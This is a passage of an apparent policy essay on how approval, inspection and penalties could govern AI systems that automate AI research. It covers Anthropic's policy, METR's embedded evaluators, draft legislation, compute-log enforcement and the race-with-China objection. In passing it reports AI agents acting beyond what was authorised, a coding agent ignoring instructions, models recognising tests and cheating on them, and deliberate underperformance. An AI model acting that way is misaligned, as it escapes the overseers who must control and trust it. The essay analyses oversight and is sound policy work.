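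Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member designated to carry out its safety policy and approve development and deployment decisions based on its risk assessments. Under the July 2026 version of the policy, staff experts draft a risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The officer and the chief executive then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. They then share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors.

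The one exception is that the board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the decision relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other companies' models already pose. This requirement is sensible because that argument could justify almost anything if rivals were careless. But if the officer and the chief executive judged the risk to be low on other grounds, they could hand most of the research to AI without the board's approval.

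The sign-off is also tied to reports issued every three to six months rather than to the start of each training run. If Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than its predecessors, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Even with the 14-day waiting period, the model could have spent weeks on capability research by then. Anthropic separately reviews models before deploying them internally, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers that review. The report also includes a review by Claude of its risk assessment, although the assessment is of Claude models.

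A company that approves its own systems is judging its own case, and there is some evidence that this matters. Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests. On the report's evidence alone, METR "would likely disagree". It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic seems to have been right about the risk, but its internal checks missed these problems, and METR's review was published in May, about three months after the release and too late to affect the decision.

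An officer inside the company can see more and decide faster than anyone outside, and Anthropic has added some protections against a bad decision. At least 200 employees receive the full risk report. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and a complaint about the officer must also reach a board member. An outside firm checks roughly once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. These measures make it harder to hide a bad decision, but they don't let anyone else block it. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so "the central principle is trust". The board must approve any change after consulting the trust, which makes changes harder, but this check is also internal to the company.

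Boards got a larger role on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and fits on one page. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agrees to four layers of control:

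- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Nobody in this arrangement approves a training run. The auditor asks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but a company could have excellent controls on research that nobody should have let it start. The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack into other systems as areas to monitor, but it doesn't mention automated AI research. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. According to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’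 AI Accord*, Trump told reporters that the companies "have to self-police".

The board committee could still be a useful starting point. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, which no evaluator can do. If the committee also had to approve each frontier training run, at least one group with power over management would have to read the evidence first. But directors have a duty to the company, and Anthropic's directors now also answer to public shareholders, so a committee would probably be better at stopping a reckless executive than at blocking a risky training run that looked profitable.

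### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. METR now has embedded evaluators at Anthropic, on terms Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work with other developers. For similar reasons, the six cannot share what they learn even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

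METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that they agreed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they contained (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the terms). This right let METR tell readers that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the October assessment, so even narrow categories can evidently cover a lot.

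The announced terms don't let METR refuse or halt a training run; it can only tell the public. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison leaves out the regulator's power to order a bank to stop what it is doing, which is the most important part of bank supervision.

The arrangement is still an improvement. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described only informal testing before release and said it did not yet have formal arrangements with developers. Other evaluators have weaker terms than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes, and only METR has reached the top of the company's three tiers of access.

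Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that METR's team is big enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He is surely right about auditing the whole company, but approving decisions is a smaller job. Six people who each work 220 days a year have 1,320 working days between them. If they did nothing else, they could spend six or seven days on each of 200 approvals a year, or 26 days on each of 50. A team of six could therefore study a developer's few dozen most important decisions each year, but five developers would need five such teams.

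### Who picks and pays the evaluators

METR works unpaid, though OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have given it free use of their models. Commercial auditors would expect a fee. A draft bill that Anthropic has given to members of Congress would let developers pay their evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls this a conflict of interest.

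The condition on payment only partly answers this objection. An auditor with a fixed fee still wants the company to hire it again next year. An unpaid evaluator has a milder version of the same problem, since it can't do its work if the company withdraws access. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though one person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open.

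Anthropic's policy addresses the danger by excluding reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, as well as anyone with a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with someone there. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also had to approve the choice of reviewers since April 2026. That is better than leaving the choice to the chief executive, but the company still chooses the reviewers.

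A law could go further by stopping developers from choosing their own evaluators. Each developer would pay a fee to a regulator, which would assign an evaluator for a fixed term, perhaps two years, that the developer couldn't cut short. The evaluator would then have little to gain from being lenient.

Giving evaluators a veto would also give companies that choose their own evaluators a strong incentive to pick compliant ones, because a veto could stop a training run worth billions. Evaluators can be more candid if they only find and report the facts, and someone with public authority decides how to respond.

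### A national agency or a court

Anthropic's draft bill would leave that decision to a judge. Politico first reported on the bill on 16 October 2026, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes how it would work. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess frontier developers and their models. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours. To stop the model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend it. No other federal body could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use.

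Under the bill, the government would have to show a foreseeable danger of very serious harm in the near future to get a model blocked. Such harm means more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's controls.

These thresholds suit an emergency, such as a released model that is about to help someone attack a power grid, but not the approval of successor models. A training run rarely poses an immediate threat. The worry is what the new model, or the one after it, will do once people have lost control, and by the time that danger is imminent, it may be too late to refuse the run. Press accounts also describe the power as covering a model's release or use, so it is unclear whether a judge could stop a training run. Even the attack on Hugging Face, which did little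 tangible damage, might not have met the thresholds.

The draft bill also places the burden of proof on the government. Officials have to show that the model is dangerous before they can stop the work, whereas an approval rule would require the developer to show that its plan is safe enough before going ahead. Evidence about successor models is poor at present, so in most cases the work would probably continue under the bill and wait under an approval rule.

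Anthropic told Reuters that its proposed AI safety bill would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But he considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi finds the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He isn't sure it would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

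Anthropic has a reason to want a judge between itself and the Trump administration, which banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, in The News International, reports that export restrictions in June forced the company to suspend access to two of its most advanced models until 1 July. The restrictions may have been justified, but they show that officials can already take a company's best models out of use for almost three weeks. An agency that approved every successor model would have far more power. It could delay a company that had criticised the president, or approve a favoured company's models first.

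An agency might equally be too weak. The bodies that Khanna, Sanders and Casar propose would start without staff, and the government employs few people who can judge frontier research. Its current role also gives it little practice. A June 2026 executive order asks developers for about a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The arrangement is voluntary, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) compares it to the pledges that the Biden administration obtained in 2023. The access also comes shortly before release, long after a model could have started work on its successor.

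### What nuclear licensing teaches

The United States has faced the problems of staffing, capture and misuse before, with nuclear power. Until 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress then split up the agency and gave its regulatory role to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Anthropic's draft would recreate something like the old conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it, since the Commerce Department's main job is to help American business grow.

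Under the traditional procedure, a power company needs one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it, and it has to make the safety case each time. Reactor operators need personal licences. The commission also stations inspectors at each plant, who work for the government even though industry fees pay for most of the commission's budget. The inspectors have a role similar to that of bank examiners, and the commission can refuse a permit.

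The first problem with the precedent is speed. The commission took almost four years, from 2008 to 2012, to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. In May 2025, Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months, but a developer that trained a new model every 90 days would still go through about six generations in that time. Slow licensing is workable for reactors because their designs stay much the same for decades, whereas AI developers change their training methods constantly. A regulator would have to license how a developer works and keep checking its practices, instead of approving one design.

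The second failure concerns what happens after approval. An agency that licensed an unsafe reactor by mistake would have a dangerous plant in one place, but that reactor would not design the next one. A wrongly approved AI model might help design its successor and produce the evidence the agency uses to decide whether to approve that successor.

The 1974 split of the Atomic Energy Commission did not make the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission independent of the White House. Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025. A new AI agency would need stronger protection from the White House, or a court that could overrule the agency's decisions.

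### What recombinant DNA committees teach

Biologists devised a more local form of approval. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, and nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. They paused some experiments, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss safeguards, and then resumed. From 1976, guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, required institutions to set up committees to review this work. Each committee must now have at least five members, including at least two who represent the surrounding community and have no other connection to the institution.

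Under the NIH's rules, the approval an experiment needs depends on its risk. A few kinds of experiment need the consent of the NIH director as well as the local committee. Many need only the committee's approval before they begin. For others, researchers only have to notify the committee when they start, and a large group is exempt. A similar system would suit automated AI research well, because developers make far too many decisions for any national agency to review. A local committee could approve most research directions and refer the most serious decisions, such as letting a new model work on its successor, to a national agency.

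The outside members also gave the public some say. Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further in 1976, when it temporarily stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of local residents to study them. After months of hearings, the residents recommended allowing the research with extra safeguards. Ordinary people can evidently weigh a technical risk if experts have to explain it to them.

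But the committees relied on the NIH's ability to withdraw funding from institutions that ignored the guidelines. A private company without NIH funding could choose whether to follow them. AI regulators lack that power over frontier developers, which don't depend on research grants, so a committee inside one would need the force of law. Its members would also face more pressure than those on a university committee, because few university experiments could determine whether the university survives.

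Recombinant DNA experiments also proved safer than many had feared, and NIH relaxed its rules from the late 1970s. Researchers could test a modified bacterium in a sealed laboratory and learn how it behaved. Committees reviewing AI might not get such clear answers, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

### Splitting the authority

The two precedents suggest dividing the job between the company and a public agency. The company would make the proposals, because its staff understand the technical work, and a named officer would sign each one so that someone is answerable for it. The agency could only refuse a proposal. It couldn't change one to suit its own purposes or order the company to build a particular model.

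Two checks should catch more mistakes than one if they rely on different evidence. Suppose a company approves 30% of its unsafe proposals, and an agency approves 20% of the unsafe proposals it receives. If their mistakes are independent, only 6% of unsafe proposals go ahead (0.3 × 0.2). If the agency sees only the company's evidence and misses everything the company missed, 30% go ahead. The strongest reason to have embedded evaluators report to the agency is that they can give it evidence the company didn't select.

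A second check also blocks more safe proposals. If the company and the agency each independently refuse 10% of safe proposals by mistake, about 19% of them will be blocked. A company could also resubmit an unsafe proposal until the agency approves it. If each review independently has a 20% chance of wrongly approving the proposal, it has a 67% chance of getting through within five attempts. The agency should therefore reject repeat proposals unless the company has changed something important.

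An agency that could only refuse approval could still misuse that power, for example by delaying a model until the company did the president a favour. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring written reasons based on published safety grounds and by letting the company appeal quickly to a court. The judge would decide whether officials had followed the law, as courts routinely do, and would not have to predict what a model might do.

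The law would also have to specify what happens if the agency doesn't answer. Treating silence as refusal would let a president stop all frontier training by leaving the agency's posts empty, while treating it as consent would let the company approve its own work whenever those posts were empty. A reasonable compromise would treat silence as consent for ordinary research directions, which the local committee has already reviewed, and as refusal for the few decisions that let a new model help build the next one. If the agency missed a deadline on one of those few decisions, a court could order it to decide.

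An international body would be poorly suited to making these decisions, because member states would have to share secrets about their best models and agree within weeks. Even in nuclear power, national regulators license the reactors, while the International Atomic Energy Agency sets safety standards and checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. An AI body could likewise set common standards for approval and check that national agencies apply them. Governments have barely begun this work, although Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China.

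## Whether a limit can be enforced on the developers it covers

An agency that can refuse a training run also has to detect runs that nobody submitted for approval. For a large developer under one government, how hard this is depends mostly on how the rule is worded. A rule is enforceable if an inspector can request specific evidence from the company and tell from that evidence whether someone broke it.

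### What an inspector would need to see

| Limit | Evidence an inspector needs | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a capability | Tests of every strong model, including models that only staff use | Developers' own tests, and outside tests of some models, often just before release |
| Ban on unapproved training runs | A complete record of computing use, matched to signed approvals | Internal data on computing use, with no public approvals to match it to |
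| Required human steps | Records of who decided what, and interviews with those people | Code-review histories, but no comprehension audits |
| Waiting period | The date training ended, and a log of which model did which research | Whatever Anthropic records about its own 14-day wait |

American law requires companies to disclose very little publicly about how far they have automated their research or how they divide their computing power, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The federal government gathered some information privately in 2024 and proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but never finalized it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make developers publish safety frameworks that cover internal models, but require nothing specific to automated research. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill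 from June 2026, would require a developer to report an internal model that showed, unprompted, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research.

Voluntary publication doesn't give outsiders enough evidence to check developers' claims. *From Claim to Check*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examined 61 claims in the public documents of 12 model developers and could directly verify only 21% of them from what the developers released. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An outside assessor helps, but the public may still not see the best evidence, as Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* about METR's redacted findings.

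A ban on a capability is the hardest of these limits to inspect, because the evidence comes from tests, and tests can miss an ability. Some testers have had only days instead of weeks with a new model, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They often share one connection with a usage cap, so they can't run large tests in time. Models have also begun to recognise tests and cheat on them. A developer might train a model to score badly on purpose. AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could probably detect this by training the model further on research tasks to see whether hidden skill appears, and by having AI auditors search the company's work for signs of such training. Inspectors would need much deeper access than most outside testers get now.

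A ban on unapproved runs depends on accounting, which is more promising. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a suitable log, in which the company records each research job's chip-hours, owner, time, code and data. The company also records which agent started the job and what further jobs it started, so an inspector could trace agent-launched work back to a person's approval.

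The inspector also has to check that the log is complete. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks, and the log should account for all of them, including idle time. Dean and Larsen say their basic method wouldn't work against a company that was trying to cheat, but they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. Suppose 6% of the chip-hours went unexplained and the chips were Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their top speed. The company could use those hours to perform about 3 × 10^24 operations every two weeks, enough to reach the Sanders and Casar threshold of 10^25 in about seven weeks. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists GPT-5's training run at 6.6 × 10^25 operations, and a run of that size would take most of a year. A company could therefore hide a moderately large run from the inspector, but would find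 it difficult to hide a frontier run.

Enforcing a waiting period requires the same log plus a reliable record of which model did each job. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, said that a legal waiting period would have to be verifiable, according to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026). Part of the technology for this may be close. Participants in a workshop run by the research group FAR.AI gave considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running, which *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes as technically tractable with current methods.

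The inspector would still have to decide whether a job counted as research meant to improve AI. AI Futures Project's stricter proposal, which would let only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier do AI research, has the same problem. The group thinks auditors could learn to make this judgement with some practice. It would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

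### How a company could evade a rule without defying it

A developer could avoid a limit by splitting one large improvement into many small ones. This is a particular problem for compute thresholds, which apply a rule only above a certain amount of training computation. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 operations and a company does four runs of 4 × 10^24, each starting from the previous model. No run crosses the threshold, but the last model has had 1.6 × 10^25 operations of training in total. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists several loopholes: fine-tuning, reusing one model to train another, enlarging an existing model, and using more computing power when a model is in use.

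The law can address this by counting all the training behind a model, including that of the models it was built from. It can also compare each new model with the last approved one, as with a waiting period. But once a model's total passes the threshold, every later change needs approval, however small. The law would have to exempt minor updates, and companies would try to fit larger ones into the exemption. If the total included the training of models used as teachers, the law would also cover many small, cheap models distilled from large ones.

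A company could instead keep a human step in name only. If one person approved 400 proposals in a 40-hour week, the average review took six minutes, and an inspector could see this from the records in an afternoon. Comprehension audits could cover approvers as well as researchers. A low refusal rate is weak evidence of careless review, because the proposals may be good. An agency could learn more by secretly submitting a few flawed proposals and seeing whether the approver caught them. These checks would take up researchers' time and delay safe work.

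Capability research can also pass as safety research, and often it is partly both. AI Futures Project suggests that companies publish the code and results of exempt safety work. A company that did capability research under that label would then fund the research alone but share the benefit with its rivals. However, companies might keep their best code and methods out of safety experiments to avoid leaking them, which would make the experiments less relevant to their real models. AI Futures Project would therefore allow approved redactions and start by requiring only about 5% of computing power to go to this kind of research, before moving to perhaps 25%.

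Dean and Larsen prefer a broad definition, under which any work that improves capabilities counts as capability research even if it also improves safety. This definition would slow a good deal of safety work. Every two weeks, the company would describe perhaps 30 projects it had labelled as non-capability work, drawn at random in proportion to the computing power they used. If projects using 10% of that power were mislabelled, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. At 2%, the chance would be only 45%, but six months of samples would almost certainly include one. Someone would still have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled.

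Finally, a developer could move the work to an affiliate abroad or pay another company to do it. A law can cover every company the developer controls, and forbid the developer to use at home any model whose training would have been illegal there. AI Futures Project would also bar developers from buying AI-generated data, so that an outside firm couldn't do part of the research and sell them the results, but this would disrupt ordinary purchases too. American inspectors also have no automatic right to enter a building in another country. Even so, a ban on using the model at home would remove much of the benefit for a developer whose staff and customers are there. Stopping a company that moved abroad entirely would require an agreement between countries.

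### When an AI system breaks the rule

A developer that starts an unapproved run has broken the rule, but an AI agent might start one that nobody at the company wanted. The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* reports that AI systems at more than one developer acted beyond what people had authorised in 2026, and that in the most serious incident the developer noticed the attack only after one of the targets had begun tracking it.

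A written requirement doesn't by itself restrain a system. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a coding agent that twice ignored an instruction written in capitals. The law therefore has to require controls that work even if the agent ignores its instructions. The computers that run large training jobs could require an approval that no agent can issue, and agents shouldn't be able to edit the log. These controls need good security throughout the company. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during its recent delay. Most of them may have been minor, but judging by the number, this takes a lot of work.

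The developer should be responsible for what its agents do, since otherwise it could blame them for any unapproved run. But if it faced the same penalty for an agent's breach as for one of its own, it would have less reason to report the incident. A fair rule would make the developer pay for any damage in either case, and add penalties if its controls were poor or it hid what had happened. Fist and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose its July incident. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

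### Penalties, whistleblowers and liability

Fines are the simplest penalty, but existing ones are tiny compared with what developers are worth. SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million, less than a millionth of the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic hoped for when it went public, according to Salvaggio. If a developer would gain $1 billion from a breach and had a 20% chance of getting caught, a fine would have to exceed $5 billion to deter it. If better inspections raised that chance to 50%, the fine would have to exceed only $2 billion.

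A regulator could hurt a developer far more by revoking its licence to train frontier models, but a government that relied on those models might be reluctant to do so. In June, Anthropic reportedly had engineers working with the National Security Agency. A milder penalty that removed the benefit of the breach would be easier to use. For example, if a developer put a new model to work ten days early, the regulator could bar it from using that model for research for 100 days.

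Criminal penalties make most sense for people who falsify records or order a run they know nobody has approved. The Sanders and Casar bill would also imprison people for some reckless breaches. This could backfire, because inspectors need staff to tell them about mistakes, and staff who feared prison for an honest mistake would be less willing to do so.

AI Futures Project thinks that if penalties were harsh enough, interviews with protected whistleblowers might be sufficient to check how a company divides its computing power. SB 53 already protects employees who reasonably believe their company's work creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, would strengthen those protections.

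Large secret projects are vulnerable to whistleblowers because so many people know about them. If 50 people knew of an illegal run and each independently had a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 92%. If agents did most of the work and only five people knew, that chance would fall to 23%. Whistleblowing therefore becomes less reliable as research becomes more automated, and inspectors will have to rely more on logs.

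Ordinary liability applies only after harm occurs, but liability for false statements can apply before it. Dean and Larsen want developers to put their computing figures in their SB 53 frameworks and later in financial disclosures, where a lie would have serious consequences. Executives could still lie, or not know what their staff were doing, but the risk of those consequences would probably make them check.

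Tech Trenches complains that nobody can verify Anthropic's delay of its next model because nobody outside the company saw the original start date. But Anthropic also mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed before selling shares. Because a false statement there carries legal risk, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something.

### Whether a developer could hide its training

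*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, makes probably the strongest case that enforcement is impossible. Much of the case comes from Anthropic, which wrote in June that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". The argument is that the chips and data have many other uses, and that whoever secretly continues while others stop could take the lead. Arms-control inspections took decades to build, and AI is moving too fast to wait that long. Goldstein adds that a pause would be infeasible without control of the chip supply chain, including physical checks, and that China is unlikely to cooperate.

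Rahman's research makes the problem look harder in one respect, because a developer could in principle spread a training run over many sites, each too small to require registration under any proposed law. Rahman estimates that it would take $31 million of hardware to pass 10^25 operations, the threshold in the Sanders and Casar pause, and $3.8 billion to pass 10^26, the threshold in SB 53.

But only a small number of companies have enough computing power to train a frontier model, and others can measure how much they use, according to a United Nations (2025) brief on verification by scientific advisers. Rahman thinks a frontier data centre is impossible to hide because it takes up too much space and uses too much electricity. Spreading the work out is also wasteful, since the $3.8 billion run would produce a model only about as good as one from an efficient run a fifth of the size. The largest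 published run of this kind used roughly 200 times less computation than SB 53's threshold, so the estimates for frontier models involve a lot of extrapolation.

Rahman concludes that chip registries, whistleblower programmes and inspections together would make it possible to monitor dispersed training again. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* goes further and calls it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret. Rahman also works at MIRI, which has an incentive to be optimistic because it has drafted an international agreement that depends on this kind of monitoring. Rahman's paper is more convincing because it also explains how current proposals would fail.

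Much of Goldstein's case concerns rivals in other countries. A large American developer has electricity bills, chip suppliers, shareholders and thousands of staff, so it would find it very hard to hide a frontier run from its own government. But an inspector who has found the data centre doesn't know what the agents inside are doing. The hardware argument therefore strongly supports a ban on large unapproved runs. It gives less support to a waiting period, which also depends on accurate logs, and least to a ban on a capability, since a company can improve an agent's tools with very little hardware.

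Goldstein's point about time is also weaker within one country, because the government doesn't have to negotiate with a rival before sending in inspectors. AI Futures Project believes the United States already needs little setup time to require its companies to slow down, and could start with a simple temporary pause while it prepared more precise rules.

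## The objection that limits hand the lead to competitors

American inspectors may be able to enforce a limit on American developers, but they have no authority over developers in China. A limit could therefore slow the companies that obey it while their rivals carry on. The objection rests on three claims:

- Automated AI research gives a decisive speed advantage to whoever uses it.
- Rivals will not hold back.
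- Falling behind them would be worse than the danger a limit avoids.

If all three are true, no company or country should limit itself first.

Even some supporters of limits accept part of this argument. Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, trace versions of the argument to the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic made the commercial version in its prospectus, telling investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

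Amodei worries about foreign governments, while Anthropic's shareholders have more reason to worry about OpenAI. A limit would affect these two rivalries very differently.

### Rival companies

A company that holds back alone can quickly lose ground to competitors. Anthropic held Claude Mythos back from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse.

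A law that covers every American developer removes most of this problem. Amodei thinks the leading American companies are only a few months apart. If a waiting period slowed them all by the same proportion, the second-place company would stay behind by the same amount of progress.

A wait would slow some companies more than others. If the previous model keeps working at half speed, a 60-day wait would slow a company with 90-day generations by 25%, but one with 180-day generations by only 14%. Over a year, the faster company would lose about 1.3 months more progress than the slower one. That could shorten a lead of a few months but probably wouldn't reverse it. Companies too far behind the frontier to be covered by the rule could also catch up a little, until their own models triggered it.

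In his September essay, Amodei claimed that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage or America's lead in AI. He is probably right about commercial advantage, at least among American companies. Whether America would keep its lead is harder to say, because Chinese companies would not have to wait.

### How far ahead American companies are

Amodei puts American companies 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and independent estimates fall within that range. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates each model by its public release, so the article suggests adding two months to account for models that American companies keep in-house. Fist and colleagues estimate the lead at about eight months.

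The gap would probably be wider if Chinese companies could not learn from American ones. They can distill American models, buy the same training data for much less a few months later, and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without these advantages they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

That estimate starts from computing power. The top American companies have roughly 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which past trends suggest should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress (IFP) calculates that distillation removes about half of that lead. The evidence on distillation is scarce, so the estimate of 13 to 14 months is much less certain than the current gap.

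### What a waiting period would cost

The table gives a rough estimate of how much progress the United States would lose in the first year of Amodei's proposed wait. It assumes an eight-month lead, 90-day generations, and a previous model that keeps working at half speed during the wait. All figures are in months of progress at the pace before the wait.

| Wait | Progress American developers lose | Lead left if Chinese developers don't slow down | Lead left if they slow down half as much |
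|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 3 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 90 days | 4 | 4 | 6 |

If Chinese developers didn't slow down, the lead would last between two years and two years and eight months. If the previous model did no research during the wait, the losses would rise to 4.8 and 6 months, and a 90-day wait would leave a lead of only two months after a year. These losses are substantial, but the United States could bear them for a while, especially since Amodei wants only a year or two of extra time.

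ChinaTalk also concludes that restricting computing power or the use of AI in research would erase a sizable part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. Its main reason is that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from. On this view, the United States might be able to regulate its companies without waiting for an agreement with China.

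An American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers that train on the outputs of American models, but this effect could weaken. Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges with its models to a distillation campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax, and later reported a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba. It has since hidden its models' full reasoning and added other defences, which early evidence suggests have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow, but an American slowdown would then do less to slow Chinese companies. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences.

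Developers would also lose more time to a limit as research became more automated. With 30-day generations, a 60-day wait that bound only American developers could use up the whole eight months in a single year if the previous model sat idle. The objection is therefore weakest now and would be strongest as AI came close to building its successors alone, which is also when a limit would matter most.

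### Whether faster research would be decisive

Nobody knows how large an advantage full automation would give. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, sets out two extremes in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. At the low end, noticeably better models would arrive every one or two months instead of every three or four. At the high end, AI would reach superintelligence within a few months to a couple of years. He expects something in between. In a comment on the essay, a member of the AI Futures Project estimated that the speed-up in early 2026 was under 50%, and predicted that the dramatic acceleration would come at around full automation.

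If that is right, a ban on full automation alone slows development little today but could slow it a great deal later. A country that kept such a ban while a rival automated everything might fall behind for good. An eight-month lead would not protect it for long against a rival improving several times as fast.

However, automated researchers need chips to run their experiments. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, each halving of that advantage shortens the lead by a little over three months (13 ÷ 4, since 16 is four doublings). American developers could therefore move half their computing power out of capability research and lose only about three months of their lead. A Chinese developer with equally good automated researchers would still have far fewer chips for them to use. This assumes that past trends continue, which they might not if AI found much more efficient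 methods.

### When each side would rather wait

The claim that rivals will never hold back assumes that racing is always in their interest. The game theorist Vincent Conitzer tests this assumption with a simple game in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). Two players, which could be companies or countries, each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player that starts gains a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage of *r* to both players, because neither can escape a disaster that the other causes.

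In the first version, the risks add up, so the expected damage is 2*r* if both start. The table shows the payoffs when *r* is 0.75, with A's payoff first.

| | B starts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.25, −0.75 |
| A waits | −0.75, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

If B starts, A gets −0.5 by starting and −0.75 by waiting. If B waits, A gets 0.25 by starting and 0 by waiting. A therefore does better by starting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both start and get −0.5 each, although each would have got 0 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and people who make the objection usually have it in mind.

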